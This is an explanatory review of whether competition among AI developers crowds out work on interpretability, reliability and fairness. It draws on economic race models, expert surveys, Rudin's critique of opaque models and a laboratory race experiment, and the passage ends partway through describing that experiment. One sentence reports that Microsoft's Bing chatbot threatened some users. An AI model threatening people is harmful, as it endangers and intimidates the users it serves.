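# Competitive pressure and the neglect of interpretability, reliability and fairness in AI development

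## What the concern claims and how it could be tested

Competitive pressure is the incentive to act faster or spend differently because a rival may win customers, investors, staff or prestige. Many researchers, officials and company employees argue that this pressure leads artificial intelligence (AI) developers to release more capable systems every few months while putting too little work into interpretability (people can understand why a system gives its outputs), reliability (the system behaves dependably) and fairness (its errors and benefits do not fall unjustifiably on some groups of people).

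The strong form of the concern is that competition causes the neglect, so a developer without rivals would spend more on interpretability, reliability and fairness than it does now. This shortfall is called crowding out. The weak form is only that these goals get less effort than they need, for whatever reason. A person can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Rules that bind every company at once should help if rivalry is the cause, but if engineers do not know how to make a large model understandable, the same rules may slow everyone down without making models easier to understand.

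*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the strong claim, with little qualification, that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments when speed provides decisive advantages". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that companies "may face trade-offs" between faster releases and investment in reducing risk, because a firm that holds a model back for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious one. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as the victim of a fabricated intimate image, so the company does not bear the full cost of its product, which economists call an externality. This argument is about what companies have reason to do, and it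 concerns risk reduction in general rather than fairness or interpretability in particular.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), by Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. It defines "ethics suppression" as ethical review that still exists on paper but has little effect on decisions, and concludes that heightened competition can cause it. The study can show that reviewers lost authority while these companies were competing, but without a similar company outside the race, it cannot show that they would have kept that authority otherwise.

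### The three goals, and how they come apart

Interpretability is the hardest of the goals to define. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word for several different things and seldom defined it. Lipton distinguished transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from explanations that a separate technique supplies afterwards. Credit scoring is an everyday example of transparency. FICO, a US credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the results, and has cited interpretability as a reason for that choice. A loan officer can see that late payments lowered a score. A model simple enough for a person to read directly in this way is called an interpretable model.

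A model with a simple form is not always easy to understand. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a single weight can be misleading. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also takes age into account. The largest neural networks are far harder to understand because they spread information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, still relies on major simplifying assumptions.

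*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: behaving the same way on repeated runs, coping with changed conditions, signalling likely failure, and keeping failures small. A customer-service program that obeys "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan" may get a high average score on a test that uses only the first wording, but its users would still call it unreliable. Signalling likely failure includes calibration, which means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time.

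Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in errors, benefits or burdens between groups. An automated telephone line that misinterprets one regional accent twice as often as others is unfair to its speakers, even if its makers didn't intend it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that bias can arise without prejudice. It adds that a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups can still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities can't use it.

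A system can meet one of these goals and fail another. The telephone line may mishear the same accent in the same way every day, which makes it reliable but unfair. The rule "tomorrow's weather will be like today's" is easy to understand but wrong whenever the weather changes. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The hospital records did show this pattern, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld the care that kept such patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on old records would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor able to read the model might have caught it.

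Evidence about one goal therefore cannot replace evidence about the other two. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable after January 2025, with fabricated answers less common, while explanations of model outputs remained unreliable. The goals also differ in how they are measured, which matters for the weak claim because "less than they need" presupposes a standard. Other industries have standards for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for a single catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and Bengio and colleagues judge that no combination of methods yet makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. NIST offers no comparable number for fairness, since ideas of what is fair vary between cultures and uses.

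### Where the pressure comes from

Rivalry for customers and investors is the most visible source of competitive pressure. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars and needed steadily better models to justify the price. Mills cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, must earn that money back while keeping customers from moving to cheaper models that anyone can download. These sums show how strong the motive for speed is, but not what anyone cut to move faster.

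Researchers also compete for prestige, usually through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Leaderboards rank models by these scores. Most evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) relies on the average success rate, which Rabanser and colleagues call "a clean optimization target". The average does not distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file, or an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. Even a team with no product to sell gains nothing on the leaderboard by working on qualities the score leaves out.

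Governments also compete over AI. Mills quotes President Trump's statement "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Bengio and colleagues observe that states increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and may hold back safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not adopting them.

A developer can be free of one of these pressures but not another. A university group has no customers but may care a great deal about leaderboards. A state laboratory may ignore both markets and leaderboards but still answer to ministers who want to beat a foreign power.

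### Who voices the concern and who doubts it

Concern about racing is common among specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts late in 2025 by the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe of 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years (more than a million deaths, for instance, or over $100 billion in losses) at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 7% if they took pragmatic precautions. But the description given to the panel already included the causal link, saying that developers race, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The ratings therefore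 measure how seriously experts take the strong claim and are not separate evidence for it.

Companies and their former staff have raised the concern too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that AI cannot be safely scaled up. By September 2026, leading companies were seeking a slowdown. It is reasonable to extend their argument to a biased hiring tool, but nearly all of these people have accidents, misuse or loss of control in mind.

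Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, make the most developed sceptical case. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that companies often race to the bottom on safety, and list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines as precedents. Those races happened because firms could push the cost of poor safety onto others, and they ended once regulation made the firms pay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these commercial results.

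Four companies are a small sample, and all of them worked under regulators who could take them off the road, so the example shows what rivalry does when such regulators exist. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as the opposite case. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms, and harm was hard to trace to any one product. A loan refused because of a biased model looks more like the harm from a social media feed than a car crash, so by their reasoning the market should punish unreliable systems sooner than unfair ones.

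Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race in civilian uses of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that permits them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. They leave military AI out of this argument. They worry more about the use of models than about their development.

Competition might also increase investment in safety. Using an economic model, Tsoy (2026) finds in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that competition among firms building products on a shared language model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, though the model's supplier may invest too little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the narrower point that liability, coordination and the commercial value of dependable systems can all change the outcome,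 so harm from competition has to be established for each setting in which it is claimed.

### Other explanations of neglect

The simplest alternative explanation is technical difficulty, which fits interpretability best. If nobody knows how to explain a large neural network, results would stay poor even if a developer had no competitors, spent heavily and had ample time.

If the neglect came from a lack of training rather than competitive pressure, it should vary between teams inside the same company and shrink after instruction, even if competition stayed just as strong. Engineers who never learned how to test a system for group differences, or how to report its uncertainty, will skip those steps with or without a deadline.

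The political climate mainly affects fairness work, and mainly in the United States. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. In December 2026 the administration also scrapped more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including one on AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). If politics is driving the neglect, fairness work should decline after such decisions while reliability work continues.

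Some people think other risks matter more. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias in its 2025 edition, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns to other assessments, though no competitor forced them to. A company could move staff from fairness to preventing cyberattacks for the same reason, and an outsider who counted only fairness staff would wrongly attribute the change to commercial haste.

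### What would separate competition from the rest

The claim that competition crowds out work on interpretability, reliability and fairness compares a developer with the same developer at the same moment without rivals, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is a developer with similar staff, money and technical problems but less competitive pressure. If it puts markedly more effort into the three goals, competition becomes the more likely explanation for their neglect elsewhere. If it neglects them just as much, the other explanations become more likely. Such developers are hard to find, and a non-profit or public laboratory usually differs from a company in many ways besides facing less competition, including the sort of people who choose to work there.

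Researchers can approximate the comparison by randomly assigning people to competitive and uncompetitive conditions, by following one company before and after a rival arrives, or by comparing markets with few and many sellers. They have to say which of the three pressures differs and what they count as effort. A company that doubles its interpretability team while its total staff grows tenfold has increased its effort measured by headcount but reduced it as a share of staff.

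Applied forecasting, the prediction of quantities that people must act on, is a useful field for testing the concern. A supermarket predicts Saturday's bread sales, a grid operator tomorrow's electricity demand, and a health agency next week's flu admissions. The outcomes are soon known, so anyone with the records can compute the error, check whether the stated ranges held as often as promised, and see whether the forecasts miss by more in poor districts than in rich ones. Some forecasting methods are also easy to understand, such as repeating last week's figure or averaging recent values with more weight on the latest. Where such a method predicts about as well as an opaque one, technical difficulty cannot explain why a developer chose the opaque one. Forecasters also face very different degrees of commercial competition, from retailers to national weather services, which makes it somewhat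 easier to carry out the missing comparison between developers under more and less competitive pressure.

Checking a forecast against outcomes fails when the forecast changes the outcome. Police who patrol where a model predicts crime will record more crime there, and the records will then seem to confirm the model. Lipton used crime forecasting to argue that people may trust a model to predict accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its training data. Forecasting models are usually far smaller than the systems that frontier labs build, so there may be no readable alternative to a chatbot even if there is one for a model that forecasts bread sales.

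## Why competition might push these goals aside

Rivalry could reduce a company's effort on interpretability, reliability and fairness in at least four ways. The company may skip checks to win a race, neglect qualities that its buyers cannot see, ignore harm to people who are not its customers, or keep a model secret because rivals could copy an interpretable one. A company with no competitors might still do the last three, so they count as effects of competition only where rivalry makes them worse.

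### The race to release first

Checking a system takes time and money that a company could spend on finishing it sooner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the costs of this work, including better data, testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work to make a system dependable. They weigh these costs against the advantages of being first, which a company can lose by spending longer on checks. The first company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors.

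Suppose two firms are about to sell similar products in a market worth 100. If they release together, they split it equally. If one releases first, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. A firm that skips its tests will be first unless the other skips them too, but skipping costs it an expected 10 in repairs, refunds and lost customers. Each firm therefore expects to earn 50 if both test and 40 if both skip. If only one skips, it expects to earn 70 and the other 20.

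| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 | 20 |
| Firm skips tests | 70 | 40 |

A firm earns 20 more by skipping tests than by running them, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip, and each earns 40 instead of the 50 it would earn if both tested. A single firm serving the whole market would earn 100 with tests and 90 without them, so it would test. This is the simplest form of crowding out, and it happens even if nobody at either firm is careless. Economists call it a collective action problem, because both firms would be better off under a rule that made them test. Such problems are not always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is one too, and customers gain from it.

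The result depends on how much a firm gains by being first. If being first brought 60 instead of 80, skipping this work would add 10 in sales and lose 10 through failures, so the firm would have no reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first in AI may turn out to be this small. Companies that enter a market late can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some researchers argue that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Askell and her two colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario rather than a prediction.

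*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same reasoning mathematically. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but the model also fits other races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

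Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, so when μ is large, a team gains little by dropping precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no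 team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two similar versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. Below, x is the winner's capability, Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best, and k is en − e + 1. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster when skill matters little | Risk when skill matters more |
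|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x/k | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, these formulas give a 50% risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, and 67% if each team knows its own or everyone's. With five teams, the risks rise to 80% and 83%. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk falls to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, to 56% if each knows only its own, and to 42% if each knows both.

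Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous because teams adjust their precautions to it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions only up to Δ/e, because beyond that point the runner-up would gain by taking greater risks to overtake it. The danger is therefore greatest when the race is close. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many competitors.

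Because of leaderboards, today's developers are probably closest to the version of the model in which every team knows every team's capability. The model's other assumptions fit ordinary products less well. It has one finish line and no buyers who might prefer a safer system, and its teams cut corners even though they would all lose everything in a disaster.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify such a race. In this November 2026 model, three frontier labs divide their computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all the labs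 to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

The difference comes from how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. For a racing lab the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later), κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule it is only r, or 0.25%, because no lab can get ahead and the labs together count the whole danger, whereas a racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own haste adds.

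Gan also raises the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. They speed up because safety research makes racing less dangerous, while the reward for arriving first stays the same. The risk of catastrophe still falls, but only from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1%. A single lab slowing to the coordinated pace also does little, because its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

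These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would devote exactly half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it cannot show that real labs do. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also covers catastrophe, not fairness, and leaves out income from customers, so a lab cannot profit from a more dependable product. Gan applies the result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets each lab set its own speed.

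### What buyers can see

A developer that is in no hurry may still put its effort into the wrong things. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay people whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

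A homeowner who hires a builder has the same problem. The builder divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can check, and courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how burdensome the work is for the builder depends only on total effort, that the builder will do a certain amount of work without extra reward, and that the job is worthless if it gets no attention to detail. If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, the builder earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on detail, so the builder moves all effort to speed and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks, so the best contract has no bonus, even though the homeowner could measure punctuality.

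The same logic gives a formula for less extreme cases. If an employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour of measured work is worth 5, an hour of unmeasured work is worth 4, and each hour of one displaces an hour of the other. The best reward is then 5 − 4 × 1 = 1, and a reward of 5 would do harm. If the two tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the reward should be higher than 5.

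AI buyers are like the homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. Buyers can compare benchmark scores and prices, but before they buy they can hardly tell how reliable or fair a system will be. The homeowner can decide not to pay for speed, but no single AI buyer can stop the market from rewarding benchmark scores. Each time one developer improves its score, its rivals stand to lose more by not improving theirs. This is an analogy, since Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employees and contractors, but they did find stronger incentives in market arrangements than inside firms. For example, owners of franchised fast-food restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no incentive pay.

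The franchise owner also keeps the value of the restaurant, which is a reason not to run it down to raise this month's sales. Reputation might give an AI company a similar reason to maintain quality if customers can trace failures back to it. Even a monopolist would neglect reliability if its buyers never noticed it, so better measurement might help more than reducing competition. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. AI companies do something similar when they set up separate safety and ethics teams. This protects the time those employees spend on the work but gives them no say over the release date.

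### Harm that falls on outsiders

In the example of the two firms, skipping tests cost the firm 10. Suppose an untested product also does 30 of harm to people who never bought it, such as job applicants whom a faulty screening tool rejects. If the firm does not pay for this harm, it still skips the tests. If it must pay for all of it, testing earns 10 more than skipping whether the rival tests (50 against 40) or skips (20 against 10). Partial liability may not be enough, since a firm that paid for half the harm would still earn 5 more by skipping.

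Askell and colleagues give the similar case of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. The problem is often worse with biased software, because the buyer may not be at risk at all. If a court buys a tool for deciding who should wait for trial in jail, defendants rather than the court suffer from its errors. Some harms are too spread out to attribute to anyone, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and others would be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

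Even a company without rivals would ignore harm to outsiders, but competition makes the problem harder to solve voluntarily, because a company that pays for precautions out of conscience has higher costs than one that does not. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which in 2018 asked for regulation that would require all companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. In Gan's model, competition also makes the problem larger. All the labs share the danger, but each considers only its own share, which shrinks as more labs join.

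### Secrecy and readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a commercial reason to avoid models that people can read. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial product with more than 130 inputs and a trade-secret formula, to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Rudin and colleagues used data from Broward County, Florida, to build a model of three rules that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from this model, since a court could write the rules on a card and use them without paying.

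According to its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published it, so it is opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. It also uses so many inputs that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, Rudin calculates, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. Defendants have trouble noticing these errors because they cannot see the formula. The company that sold the score loses nothing when a typing mistake keeps a prisoner in jail too long.

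Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, warn that companies may avoid interpretable models because they are easier to steal. For example, a thief can send a lender's model thousands of made-up loan applications, record its decisions and train a copy on them. Accurate explanations of those decisions speed up the copying, because each one reveals how the model treats a whole group of applicants.

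Zhong and colleagues offer a partial solution. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It can tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the rule applies at every age. The applicant gets a reason for the decision, and anyone trying to steal the model is slowed down. However, outsiders still can't inspect the whole model for bias, and a young applicant might wrongly conclude that getting older would help. Companies can also make money from readable models without this method. Zhong and colleagues note that simple additive models, in which each factor contributes points to a total, are the most common kind in financial risk scoring.

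Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. On such data, after careful preparation, simple models often do about as well as neural networks, so quality alone may not explain why companies choose opaque models, and secrecy may be part of the reason. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the various algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of records. Because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions by much more than that. Rudin also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no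 units, and it isn't based on data.

The usual reply is that simple models, such as rule sets, decision trees and linear models, fall behind on complex tasks. A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, takes this view. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but thinks researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. For tabular data, the evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that when Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks from drug research, the readable models were only slightly less accurate than opaque combinations of models. It also describes a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

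*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to have readable internal features. It beat simpler readable models on nearly every dataset tested, matched the opaque models on two, and came slightly behind the best of them on another. Simple readable models therefore lose some accuracy, and a more elaborate readable model can recover most of it.

Even when a readable model is equally accurate, it can take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and finds that methods designed to keep a model as small as possible took significantly longer to train. Rudin acknowledges the extra work. Finding the best small model is a hard computing problem, someone with knowledge of the field has to decide what "readable" should mean there, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it. But Rudin argues that in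 a high-stakes decision a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. A company in a race may see it differently, since the analyst's work delays the release and the flaw mostly hurts someone else. A small loss of accuracy can also matter more to a developer than to a user if a leaderboard ranks systems by small differences.

Rudin proposes a rule against opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Either rule would remove much of the incentive to keep models secret, although Rudin concedes that too broad a ban could discourage companies from useful work.

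### When competition rewards care

Most industries do not race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies, for example, gain a lot from reaching the market early but still test their products. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, self-regulation, lawsuits and customers, which together make drug companies pay for more of the harm they do. The researchers argue that the market can make companies careful if customers can find out how dependable a product is, before or after buying it, and prefer a dependable one. The company must also expect to deal with the same customers and regulators again, so that it has reason to protect its reputation. Askell and colleagues believe that AI companies have weaker incentives of this kind than companies in other industries, chiefly because customers, regulators and even the developers find it hard to judge how risky a system is.

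Tsoy's finding that competing firms invest extra in safety similarly depends on the firms bearing the cost of accidents. When a travel agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays fines. Each agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. If accidents cost the agency nothing, its best safety investment under Tsoy's formulas is zero.

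Tsoy compares competing firms with firms that coordinate, but the strong claim requires a comparison with a firm that has no rivals. For two firms, Tsoy's formulas imply that a given cut in accident costs is worth about 11% less to each when their products are almost identical than when they are unrelated, because a firm with a close rival sells less. Each firm therefore spends somewhat less on safety than it would alone, though more than the two would if they coordinated. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that no firm can drive the others out of the market. The model's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

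Competition can also encourage safety work that improves the product. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examine how strongly reputation, regulation and usefulness motivate Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do each kind of safety research. Their clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies had a strong reason to adopt it.

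Delaney and colleagues see a good commercial case for research that helps systems cope with unusual inputs. It lets companies sell AI for uses such as surgery and driving, and avoid embarrassments like the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users. But a more cautious system may have slightly lower peak performance. The commercial case for mechanistic interpretability is less direct. Customers are unlikely to notice progress, although it impresses the technical staff that companies want to hire and may help engineers design better models. A company might also worry that success would hasten laws requiring it to explain its systems.

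### Which goals each mechanism threatens

A race to release AI systems mainly threatens work that has to happen between finishing a system and releasing it, such as testing whether it copes with changed conditions and whether it makes more errors for some groups than for others. Research into the inner workings of large neural networks takes years and rarely delays a release, but a race would hurt it by drawing away staff and computing power. The effort of building a model that people can understand comes early in a project, when a team short of time will choose whichever method gives good results soonest.

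Buyers can judge reliability more easily than interpretability or fairness, at least in everyday use. A company whose transcription software garbles every tenth sentence will notice and may change supplier. But a buyer may take months to discover rare failures or misplaced confidence. Competition could therefore improve everyday reliability without fixing the rare and most damaging failures.

Fairness is more vulnerable to competitive pressure than interpretability or reliability. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021) observe in *On Fairness and Interpretability* that a person can judge an explanation from a single decision, but judging fairness usually requires looking at many decisions and the process behind them. A rejected loan applicant sees one refusal and cannot tell whether the lender refuses similar people from another neighbourhood less often. The applicant is often not the customer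 either, so the lender may lose nothing by treating applicants unfairly. Deepak P and colleagues also argue that understandable results increase users' trust in a way that fairness may not, at least in the short term, so interpretability will be more popular and private companies, which develop most AI, will put it ahead of fairness.

Their short position paper has no data on what companies spend, and Rudin's argument about secrecy seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. Both arguments can be true, because a company can provide explanations without a readable model. It can keep the model secret and attach a separate tool that produces a plausible reason for each result. Rudin objects that if such a tool agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody outside the company knows which. If both arguments hold, companies under competitive pressure are likely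 to offer plenty of explanations, fewer readable models and even less fairness work.

The goals can also conflict. Deepak P and colleagues cite Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who showed that making a simple, readable model more complex can improve both its accuracy and its fairness. A company that gives up readability for accuracy may therefore get a fairer model, although outsiders would find its fairness harder to check.

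## Experiments and comparisons between markets

An experiment can test the theory that developers take less care when they have rivals, but only with small, simplified tasks. Comparing markets with many sellers to those with few captures real pressure, but that pressure was not assigned at random, so the markets may differ in other ways.

### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of strangers to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose whether to develop it safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player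 earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner who chose unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

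These rules reward a little unsafe play whatever the cap. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its average length, and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. Playing unsafe once is enough to win outright and carries only a 10% chance of a setback even under the 90% cap, so it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 units. Playing unsafe in every round would earn about 109 units under the 10% cap but only 12 under the 90% cap. Against an opponent who always plays unsafe, a player who always plays safe loses the race and earns about 5 units.

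The researchers recruited 471 paid participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. But participants chose unsafe in about 56% of rounds under either cap, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

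Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after noticing that participants did not behave as their model had predicted. Unsafe play rose to 64%, a statistically significant increase. But this group played in a later wave of the experiment, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. The effect of the cap was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

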